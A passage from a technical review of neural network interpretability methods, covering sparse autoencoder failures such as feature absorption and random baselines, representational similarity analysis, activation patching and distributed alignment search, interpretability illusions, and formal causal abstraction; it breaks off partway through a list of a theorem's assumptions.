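*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) checked directions against a concept without borderline cases, the first letter of a word. The paper used autoencoders that Google DeepMind had published for the Gemma 2 2B model. In one of these, a direction seemed to stand for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which is high only if a direction catches most of the right cases and few wrong ones, was 0.81. But it did not activate on the word "short", although the model could identify that word's first letter.

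On that word, a direction for "short" was active instead. It pointed only slightly towards "starts with S", with about a fifth of the main direction's similarity to a probe for the letter. But it was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of information about the S. Switching it off made the model much less likely to answer "S". Switching it off had little effect, however, if the researchers first removed the part that pointed towards "starts with S".

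Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and the sparsity penalty causes it. The word "short" always starts with S, so encoding both the word and its first letter in one direction incurs a smaller penalty than activating two. The researchers reproduced the effect with four artificial concepts. An autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when the second occurred only with the first, the direction for the first was inactive whenever the second was present.

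Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in longer and sparser lists. They think their figures are too low because they counted only cases where a single other direction had clearly taken over. None of the published autoencoders matched an ordinary linear probe at identifying first letters. The model itself handled "short" correctly, so the error was in the autoencoder's description of the network. But a team that used an autoencoder direction to detect deceptive behaviour, for example, would not know which cases it missed.

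### Longer and shorter lists

Researchers choose how many directions an autoencoder learns. Some had hoped that, with enough directions, it would learn each of a network's true concepts once, and that none of these concepts could be divided into simpler ones. Leask and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, an early language model, using autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 directions.

The first experiment moved directions from longer lists into shorter ones. If adding a direction improved the shorter list's reconstruction, the shorter list had been missing something. For example, 657 directions in a list of 1,536 had no close match in a list of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". Other directions mostly repeated what the shorter list already covered, often in finer detail.

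The researchers then trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first, to see whether those directions could be broken into parts. A direction for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, German things and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a direction's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right direction from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions.

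Leask and colleagues conclude that no list length gives the one correct set of concepts, and they advise researchers to try several lengths and choose one that suits the task. This resembles Floridi's view that the right level of abstraction depends on the purpose. A short list might have one direction for ships, and a longer one might have separate directions for ferries, tankers and tugs. A team may therefore fail to find a direction for its intended concept because of the list's length.

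### Random baselines

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a good measure of learned concepts should give it a low score. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. In many settings, the names given to the autoencoders' features scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The scores fell to nearly chance only in a control test that kept the trained network but gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared, so the input carried no consistent information about which word it was.

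This suggests that much of the score comes from the text. A random network scrambles its input but still represents the same word in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction for "Tuesday" and a language model can name it. In the random networks, however, the directions mostly responded to one or a few particular words at every depth, while in the trained networks they became less tied to particular words in later layers. The naming score didn't reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues stress that they are not claiming autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks.

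Korznikov and colleagues introduced randomness into the autoencoder. They began with artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, four popular autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of directions for each input, recovered 43%. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions.

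On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, the researchers compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose directions had to stay near their random starting points:

| Test | Fully trained | Random baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance accounted for | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Naming score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one direction | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

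In the last test, a successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

"Random" is a slightly misleading word for this baseline, because its directions could still learn a good deal. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but that allows a similarity of 0.6 with another direction at right angles to the starting point. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the variance accounted for fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. Detection with a single direction barely got worse, since with more than 70,000 directions to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment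 of sparse autoencoders.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

If autoencoders do recover a network's concepts, probes built on their directions should work well. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. They simulated a researcher who chose whichever of several standard methods looked best for each task, then added autoencoder-based probes to the options. The simulated researcher chose the new probes for 14 tasks, and the average result got slightly worse. The new probes also didn't help on average when data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, where the team had expected them to be most useful.

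Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested the names more directly in *AxBench*. They took 500 names from published lists for the Gemma 2 models. For each one, a language model wrote passages that expressed the concept and passages that did not, including near misses that used a related word in another sense. They tested each method on detecting the concept and, separately, on steering Gemma 2 to write about it. Steering scores range from 0 to 2 and also depend on how fluent and relevant the answers are.

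| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder direction with that name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder direction chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The concepts were the names of the autoencoders' own directions, so 0.695 is a poor result. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose a direction (last row), detection rose to 0.917, so the lists usually did contain a suitable one and the names were much of the problem. Steering did not improve. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to automatic naming, which tends to produce names for particular words and miss broader ideas.

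### Replies and newer tests

Defenders of the method reply that such comparisons miss its purpose. *Position* (2025) accepts that autoencoders may be worse than other methods at handling known concepts, but argues that they are especially good at discovering unknown ones, such as hidden biases or spurious correlations. Kantamneni and colleagues provide an example. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, the direction that best separated the two responded mainly to full stops. The AI passages more often ended in one, so a classifier could use punctuation as a proxy for authorship. They add that they could have found this with an ordinary probe by looking at which words activated it most.

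Another reply is that better names give better results. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, named directions by matching them to tags that Stack Exchange users had put on their posts, such as "baseball". With these names, steering often came close to the results that Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, a light form of further training, though it still fell short of prompting. Although the matching relied mostly on correlation, the directions also had the expected effect on what the model wrote. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between directions and tags, so their results show that some directions are named accurately, while many others could still be misnamed.

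Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, developed a test that can expose proxies in image models. They first match directions to attributes that people have labelled, allowing several directions to share one attribute. Then they use pairs of synthetic images that differ in a single attribute. If only a bird's belly changes, from plain to striped, the directions for "striped belly" should switch on and those for "plain belly" should switch off. Similarly, if a team removed the ship from a picture and left the water, a direction matched to "ship" that actually tracked water would stay on.

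Klotz and colleagues' measure was the only one they compared that reliably separated trained autoencoders from untrained ones. They found that longer lists matched the labels better but often responded less well to the changed images, and recommend lists of moderate length. The test needs labelled attributes, so it can't be applied directly to the unknown concepts that defenders hope to discover. Somebody would first have to guess what a new direction stands for and then make images to test the guess.

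### Comparing similarities

Representational similarity analysis, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced to neuroscience in 2008, compares which inputs two systems treat as alike, without looking for individual directions. The systems can be as different as a brain and a computer program, because the method uses only the distances between inputs within each system. Mondorf and colleagues made a related comparison when they asked whether puzzles with the same concept had similar activations.

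Suppose people see pictures of a ship at sea, a ship in dry dock and an empty sea, and rate the difference between each pair on a scale from 0 to 10. One network has a layer with the units 3H and W, where H is 1 if the picture shows a hull, W is 1 if it shows water, and each is otherwise 0. Hulls therefore affect this layer's activations more than water does. Another network's layer has the units H and 3W. In the first network, the ship at sea is at (3, 1) and the ship in dry dock is at (3, 0), so the distance between them is 1.

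| Pair | People | Layer with 3H and W | Layer with H and 3W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ship at sea, ship in dry dock | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Ship at sea, empty sea | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Ship in dry dock, empty sea | 9 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Researchers often compare the order of the distances rather than their sizes. The first layer puts the pairs in the same order as people do, so the rank correlation is 1. The second layer swaps the first two pairs, which gives a correlation of 0.5. Real studies use many more pictures because three pairs have only six possible orders, so a random order would match perfectly one time in six.

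Even with a perfect score, the first network's output could still depend entirely on W, in which case it would classify the empty sea as a ship. The score also doesn't show what any single unit stands for, because rotating the whole space mixes the units without changing any distances. Finally, the result depends on the pictures. With two ships at sea and an empty car park, both layers give distances of 0, 3.2 and 3.2, so comparing distances could not distinguish the hull layer from the water layer.

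### Human judgements as the standard

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations Across Abstraction Levels* (*Nature*, 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues used human similarity judgements to change networks as well as to assess them. They started from a large collection of odd-one-out choices, in which people saw three pictures and picked the one that fitted least. They adjusted one vision model to imitate these choices and people's uncertainty about them, then used it to predict choices for many new sets of three pictures. They then trained other vision models to reproduce those predictions.

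"Abstraction" in their title refers to how broad a category is. Some tests used three pictures from quite different categories, some used three from the same category, and others used two from one category and one from another. The retrained models agreed better with people at all these levels. They also did better on a range of ordinary tasks, including some with pictures unlike the training data. So training on similarity judgements can improve a network's organisation in ways that help its performance. But the improvement took extra training, and the results give no reason to expect the same organisation in a network that has only learned from labels.

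Typical human judgements may also not be what a designer wants. Asked to pick the odd one out of a dolphin, a shark and a dog, some people will choose the dog because it lives on land, and others the shark because it isn't a mammal. The designer of a system for counting marine animals wants the dolphin grouped with the shark, while the designer of a zoology guide wants it grouped with the dog. Averaging the judgements of people who weren't told what the grouping was for mixes the two. The average could even favour a proxy, such as water for ships, if most people think a ship at sea looks more like an empty sea than like a ship surrounded by scaffolding.

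In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared language models with people's categories, using classic psychology experiments that covered 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. Groups based on the models' representations of the words matched the human categories better than chance. Most people also consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but the models' representations reflected such judgments of typicality only weakly.

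Shani and colleagues also scored categories on how well they balance simplicity against lost detail, using a measure related to the information bottleneck. By this measure, the models' categories were more efficient than the human ones. They suggest that people accept less compact categories because they need flexibility and rich context. The original analysis used the numbers each model stores for a word before processing any context, so it provides little evidence about what later layers do with the word.

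A mismatch in typicality may be harmless for a designer. A penguin is as much a bird as a robin is, and a ship detector that treated a flat barge as only marginally a ship would be closer to human judgments but less useful. A team has to decide whether it wants the model to capture the category or people's intuitions about it before it can tell whether a low similarity score is a problem.

### The same picture from two kinds of network

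In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that produce the same output but were created in different ways. Each network draws one picture by taking a position as input and returning the colour at that position. Researchers can therefore see everything a unit does by plotting its activation at every position.

Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they liked and the site produced variations of them. Over many rounds, the networks grew and changed, and one came to draw a skull. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train another network to draw nearly the same skull.

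In the Picbreeder network, units corresponded to recognisable parts and symmetries of the face. Changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. In the trained network, the units' pictures looked like irregular patchworks, and changing single weights mostly distorted the image. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured, because it handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of the face, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled, because changes to one part disturb others. They suggest that large networks may have the same defect, and that it could harm their ability to generalise, be creative and keep learning.

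The case is unusually clear because the researchers can check every position in a picture. Two networks can give the same output at every position and still differ in whether anything inside them corresponds to a mouth. This difference matters when someone changes the network, for example by training it further.

It is unclear how far this applies to large networks, and Kumar and colleagues present it as a hypothesis. The trained network was fitted to only one skull, with its mouth in one position, so nothing in its training rewarded representing the mouth as a separate part. Training on thousands of faces would reward this more. Picbreeder's visitors, by contrast, kept choosing among variations, which probably favoured networks whose pictures changed in sensible ways. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate gradient descent as the cause. A coordinated change to many weights might also open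 the trained skull's mouth, even though changing any single weight does not.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives a more optimistic picture of large networks. It reports that as language models improve, the similarities between their representations of captions become more like those between vision models' representations of the matching images. The agreement was still low, about 0.16 on a scale that goes up to 1. Higher agreement would not settle the dispute over the skulls, because two networks can have the same distances between inputs even if one represents the mouth with a single unit and the other spreads it over hundreds.

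## Evidence from swapping internal states

To find out which information a network uses, researchers can run it on one input, replace some of its activations with those from another input, and see how the answer changes. Comparing distances between inputs doesn't show this. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, turned activation swapping into a test of whether a network carries out a particular algorithm.

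### Adding three numbers

One example is a network that adds three numbers. A person might add the first two, remember the sum, and then add the third. Suppose researchers suspect that the network does the same, and that a certain group of units stores the sum of the first two.

Researchers test this with a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), and a source input, such as (4, 5, 7). They run the network on the source input and record the activations of the units being tested. Then they run it on the base input while holding those units at the recorded values. This procedure is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching.

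In the algorithm, the same swap replaces the stored sum 1 + 2 = 3 with 4 + 5 = 9, so the answer should be 9 + 3 = 12. Networks that work in other ways give different answers:

| What the swapped units hold | Output after the swap |
| --- | --- |
| The sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| The sum of the last two numbers | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| The sum of all three numbers | 16 |
| The sum of the first two numbers, which the network never uses | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

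All four networks answer every ordinary question correctly, and a probe could decode the sum of the first two numbers as easily from the units in the last row as from those in the top row. Therefore, only the swap shows whether a network uses that sum.

The choice of source matters. With (4, 5, 6), a network that stores the sum of the last two numbers would give 1 + 11 = 12, the same answer as the algorithm. The answers match whenever the third number exceeds the first by the same amount in both inputs.

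Researchers therefore try many pairs of base and source inputs and measure interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network outputs what the algorithm predicts. If each of the three inputs is a whole number from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs to the network and a million pairs. Across all the pairs, a network that stores the sum of the first two numbers scores 100%, while one that stores the sum of the last two scores 6.7%.

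If every intervention on the algorithm's variables matches one on the network in this way, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The match depends on an alignment map, a function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. Swapping and then translating must give the same result as translating and then swapping, much as in Hoare's condition for programs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* proposes this relation as an account of what it takes to implement a computation. Like Chalmers's reply to Putnam, this account rules out mappings that cover only what actually happened.

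The paper includes a small network with two units that compare two numbers, a and b. One unit computes ReLU(a − b) and the other computes ReLU(b − a). When a is 3 and b is 5, the activations are 0 and 2. When a and b are both 4, both activations are 0. The alignment map maps equal activations to "same" and unequal ones to "different", ignoring the size of the difference.

Geiger and colleagues swapped internal states in two language networks that judged whether one sentence followed from another. BERT, which was right about 88% of the time, partly matched an algorithm based on the logical structure of the sentences, while a simpler network that was right about 46% of the time did not.

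### Distributed alignment search

A network may spread a variable over many units, so that swapping any one group of units fails. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a network that answers "yes" only if two inputs, p and q, are both 1. It has two units:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

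The network outputs "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. If the base input is p = 0, q = 1, then (h₁, h₂) is (−0.34, 0.94), and if the source input is p = 1, q = 1, it is (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the base's p with the source's should change the output to "yes", since both inputs would then be 1. But replacing only h₁ gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the output is still "no".

The weights in this network rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. If the researchers rotate the activations back by the same angle, the two coordinates are p and q. They can then swap the first coordinate and rotate the result forward again by 20 degrees, which gives (0.60, 1.28). The two values sum to 1.88, and the network answers "yes".

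In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it in these steps:

1. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both sets of activations.
2. Replace some of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's.
3. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its calculation.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and use gradient descent to adjust the rotation.

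The network's own weights stay fixed during the search, but researchers must repeat it for many layers and input positions. *PLOT* (2026) tries to reduce this work by first matching the effects of all the algorithm's variables to those of all the candidate locations.

### Same and different

Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a puzzle that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. They trained a small network until it solved the puzzle perfectly, and then compared three algorithms that also solve it perfectly. The scores are for the network's first layer:

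| What the algorithm stores | Best score with a learned rotation | Best score without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Whether the left pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Guessing would score about 0.50. Each figure is the best of several attempts, measured on the same data used to train the rotation, so it may be slightly too high. But an error of that size is far too small to explain the gap between the relations and the object's identity.

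The adding network could get a perfect score without storing the sum of its first two numbers. It could keep them separately and add all three numbers at the end. Swapping both stored numbers would then give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, the same result as if the network had stored their sum. To detect this, researchers can try to swap only one of the two, which would give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If the units hold only the sum, there is no separate first number to swap.

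Geiger and colleagues made this check by learning a second rotation within the coordinates that the first had found. In the puzzle network, they couldn't separate out the identity of the first object (the score was 0.51), so the network had stored the relation itself. They got a different result for a version of BERT that judged pairs of sentences such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car" instead of "taxi". An algorithm that stored whether one word implied the other scored 1.00. But the coordinates split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with a score of up to 0.98, so BERT had kept the two words there and could have worked out the relation later.

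The researchers also tried the method on networks with random weights, to see if it could succeed where there was nothing to find. It failed on small networks, but its scores rose when the layer had far more units than there were numbers in the input. A large network has so many directions that some will have the desired effect by chance.

### Price ranges in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied an extended version of the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights. Their version also learns how many coordinates each variable needs. They gave Alpaca a price range and an amount, and told it to say yes only if the amount was in the range. It was right 85% of the time. They then tested four algorithms, each of which would always be right:

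| What the algorithm stores | Best score | Score with a random rotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The range as a whole | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The algorithms predict different results for the same pair of inputs. Suppose the base has an amount of $1 and a range of $2 to $6, and the source has an amount of $5 and a range of $3 to $8. If Alpaca stores whether the amount is above the lower limit, the swap changes this value from false to true. Since $1 is also below $6, Alpaca should output yes. If Alpaca stores the midpoint of the range instead, the swap changes it from $4 to $5.50. The $1 amount is then $4.50 from the midpoint, more than the $2 that is half the base range's width,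 so Alpaca should still output no.

The results clearly favour the algorithms that check the limits. However, for the algorithm that checks both limits, 14% of the swaps did not have the predicted result. Alpaca's own mistakes seem to explain little of this, because the share of swaps with the predicted result rose only from 86% to 88% when Wu and colleagues used inputs that Alpaca had answered correctly.

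The rotations also worked in new situations. One that the researchers trained on a range of $5.49 to $8.49 scored 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on a range of $2.51 to $5.51. When they added irrelevant text before the instructions, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No", the score for both limits was still 0.83. A model of the same design with random weights scored at most 0.69 in the original setting, about what it would get by always giving the most common answer (0.66), and zero in the new ones. Testing a rotation in new situations is therefore a good way to expose a match that arose by chance.

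### Changing one attribute and leaving the others

A designer usually also wants a concept to be separate from others. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that tests this with cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For example, a language model normally completes "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe". If researchers replace the part of its activations that encodes the continent with the same part for Tokyo, the completion should change to "Asia". With the same swap, the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

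The benchmark averages two scores. One is how often the swap changes the attribute it is meant to change, and the other is how often the remaining attributes stay the same. These are results for Llama2-7B, in per cent:

| What the researchers swapped | New entities, such as unseen cities | New wordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the activations at the chosen location | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder directions | 48.6 | 46.8 |
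| Directions from a probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| The same, with training to leave other attributes alone | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Swapping the whole internal state can't score much above 50%, because it changes all the attributes together. Distributed alignment search scores higher, and higher still when its training penalises side effects, but even the best result is far from 100%.

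Huang and colleagues found that no method they trained with labels could separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, though language and continent could be separated. This may not be a fault in the model. If Paris were in Japan, people there probably would speak Japanese, so a designer might want a change of country to affect the language. RAVEL's scoring assumes that the designer wants each attribute to change on its own.

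### Swaps that work through inactive pathways

After a successful swap, it is tempting to conclude that the network normally uses the part that researchers changed. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can be wrong. Their simplest example is a network that returns whatever number x it receives. It has three units, with activations (x, 0, x), and its output is

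0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The number passes through h₃. The output never depends on h₁, so h₁ is disconnected. The unit h₂ could affect the output, but it is dormant because it is 0 for every input.

If the base is 1 and the source is 5, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Researchers swap the component along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The activations differ by 4 along h₁ and are the same along h₂, so the swap adds 2 to each. The new activations are (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network doesn't use this direction for any ordinary input, but the swap makes it look as if the direction stores x. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

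Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The correct next word is "Mary", and earlier research had identified the parts of the model that signal the repeated name's position. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for this signal in a layer that contributes little to the task. They then measured how much each swap reduced the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. At 0% the gap is unchanged, and above 100% the wrong name scores higher on average.

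| What the researchers swapped | Layer that contributes little | Main stream of activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that later calculations can't read, the direction lost most of its effect in the layer that contributes little. Removing this part made little difference in the main stream, where the model carries the signal. They therefore want further evidence that a direction is one the network normally uses, but they don't reject the method.

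In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad because intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They also argue that the cases found in practice are artifacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The three-unit network gives some support to the objection about the definition. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that describing the network's activations in rotated coordinates makes the "illusory" direction take over the role of h₃ and moves the labels "disconnected" and "dormant" to other directions. They reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components of the model.

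*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) measures the problem by comparing the effect of swapping each learned direction with the effect of swapping all the activations at the same location, which involves no training. In one example, a small language model judged a film review. Swapping all its activations at one word in layer 10 had 9% of the effect of replacing the whole review, while swapping a single learned direction there had 86%. In six small models, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the full swap at 16,489 of 18,221 locations.

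Swapping part of an internal state can have more effect than swapping all of it if the rest has an opposing effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. For example, a direction might have an effect of 1.21 and the remainder −0.21, for a total of 1. The usual training objective rewards larger effects, so it favours such directions. When the researchers changed the objective to target the effect that the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared.

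Wu and colleagues were right that training matters a great deal. But the excess appears under the method's standard objective, and in many places where a full swap has no significant effect, so Makelov and colleagues' worry applies well beyond their own examples. Accuracy can hide the excess because it measures only whether an answer changes, not by how much.

### Swaps that leave the natural range

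Swapping may also create activations that no input would produce. Suppose a layer has two units and its natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that almost any shape has this problem. They also found it in practice with three common methods, including the one Wu and colleagues used on Alpaca.

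Divergence is often harmless. If later layers respond only to whether a coordinate is positive, an unusually large positive value changes nothing. It can mislead, however, if it activates a part of the network that is normally silent. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, a unit computes

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

and is 0 for every natural input of either class, A or B. The natural activations for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The researchers take the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and add it to the first B input. The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which sets the silent unit to 0.5 and changes the answer to A. The answer is the expected one, but the network never reaches it this way by itself. The same change can also have unexpected effects in a context that the researchers didn't test.

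As a remedy, they propose adding a penalty when training the rotation. For each swap, they find natural inputs for which the algorithm's variables have the values the swap should produce, and average the activations on those inputs. The penalty grows as the swapped activations move away from this average. In the adding network, a swap that combines a stored sum of 9 with a third number of 3 should produce activations like the natural ones for (4, 5, 3), (2, 7, 3) and similar inputs.

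In the Alpaca experiment, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting rotations also worked better on classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues say that the penalty lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways but doesn't guarantee that there are none, and that it doesn't distinguish harmless from harmful divergence.

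The penalty also requires natural examples of each combination. If every ship in a team's photographs is afloat, the team has no natural activations for a hull without water, which is the case it most needs to test.

### Writing the intended abstraction as an algorithm

A high score supports a particular algorithm under a particular alignment map, for the inputs tested. Wu and colleagues write in the Alpaca paper that a score of 100% would identify a correct causal structure, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction". For example, an algorithm that stores both price limits and a less detailed one that stores only the lower limit can both describe the same network. A low score doesn't prove that the structure is missing, since the network might store a variable in a form that no rotation can isolate. Restricting the map to rotations is still useful, because an unrestricted map can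 match almost any algorithm to a network.

The choice of inputs matters as much here as it does for probes. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which uses the method to study how a Llama model calculates with cyclic concepts, defines accuracy as a proportion of the pairs in a chosen dataset. Suppose the ship team writes an algorithm that stores whether there is a ship and then reports it. The team tests the algorithm by swapping the water unit W in the network that relies on water. The score is 95% if the source photographs come from the original 1,000, and 0% if they show empty seas and ships in dry dock.

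This algorithm is also too simple to reveal much about the inside of a network. Any network that classifies the photographs correctly would pass if the team swapped its final score, so the team would learn nothing beyond the network's accuracy. To learn more, the designers have to specify which intermediate variables they want and how these should combine.

Suppose designers want a system that reports only ships at sea. They could write an algorithm that stores whether there is a hull and whether there is water as separate variables, and outputs "yes" if both are present. If the base photograph shows an empty sea and the source shows a ship in dry dock, replacing the base's hull value with the source's should change the output to "yes". A network with a single unit for "ship at sea" would still output "no", because that unit is 0 for both photographs. The network might classify every photograph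 correctly, but it doesn't have the separate concept of a ship that the designers intended.

The designers need a written algorithm to know which of these answers to expect. They have to decide that hull and water are separate variables, and that moving a ship from the sea to a dry dock should change only the water variable. They don't have to define a hull in terms of pixels, because people can label the photographs for hulls and water.

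## Proofs about how freely networks can be matched to algorithms

After writing its intended abstraction as an algorithm, a team must still decide which alignment maps to allow between the network and the algorithm. If it allows every map, a perfect match shows almost nothing about how the network works. Researchers have proved this using a definition of causal abstraction that applies to far more than neural networks.

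### The formal definition

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) defines abstraction as a relation between two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with equations that give the value of each one in terms of others. An intervention sets some of the variables to chosen values and overrides their equations. In one of the paper's examples, 99 people vote on a proposal after a campaign with two advertisements. A detailed model, L, has a variable for every vote. A simpler model, H, has variables only for the number of votes in favour in each of three groups of 33 people and for which side won.

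A function τ takes each state of L to a state of H, in this case by adding up the votes in each group. It also determines which interventions correspond to each other. Setting variables X to the values x in L corresponds to setting variables Y to the values y in H if

{τ(s) : s is a state of L in which X = x} = {t : t is a state of H in which Y = y}

For example, making 20 members of the first group vote in favour and the other 13 against corresponds to setting that group's total to 20. Making just one member vote in favour does not correspond to any intervention on H, because the total could still be anything from 1 to 33.

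Let ω(i) be the intervention on H that corresponds to an intervention i on L, and let L(i) and H(ω(i)) be the states that the two models reach afterwards. H is a τ-abstraction of L if:

- every state of H is τ(s) for some state s of L;
- the allowed interventions on H are exactly those that correspond to allowed interventions on L;
- τ(L(i)) = H(ω(i)) for every such pair of interventions.

According to *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), the first condition has no mathematical benefit, but people expect an abstraction to be simpler than the original. The last condition holds in the election because the result depends only on how many people vote in favour. If one person's vote counted twice, two states with the same totals could have different winners, and the totals would not be an abstraction.

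An abstraction is strong if every possible intervention on H has a counterpart in L. It is also constructive if each variable in H depends on its own separate group of variables in L, as each total depends on its own 33 votes. Geiger and colleagues applied constructive abstraction to neural networks. A researcher then only has to specify which units each variable depends on, and how.

Beckers and Halpern tightened an earlier definition by Rubenstein and colleagues, which let people choose ω separately from τ. They showed that this freedom could make significantly different models look equivalent. Their own definition leaves only τ to choose, but for neural networks that still allows a great deal of freedom.

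### The theorem and its assumptions

Distributed alignment search redescribes a layer's activations by rotating them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) considered allowing any reversible function of the activations instead, however complicated. They proved under five assumptions that, for any network and any algorithm, some such function matches the two with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. This accuracy covers only swaps that use values from real inputs or from earlier swaps.

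The assumptions are fairly mild:

- It is possible to number the inputs one by one. This is true of texts, and of digital images of a given size.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights have this property with probability 1, ignoring rounding. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations.
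- For every answer and every layer, some activations in that layer make the network give that answer, without a tie. This can fail in language models whose layers are too narrow for their vocabulary, but it seems to hold in practice.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

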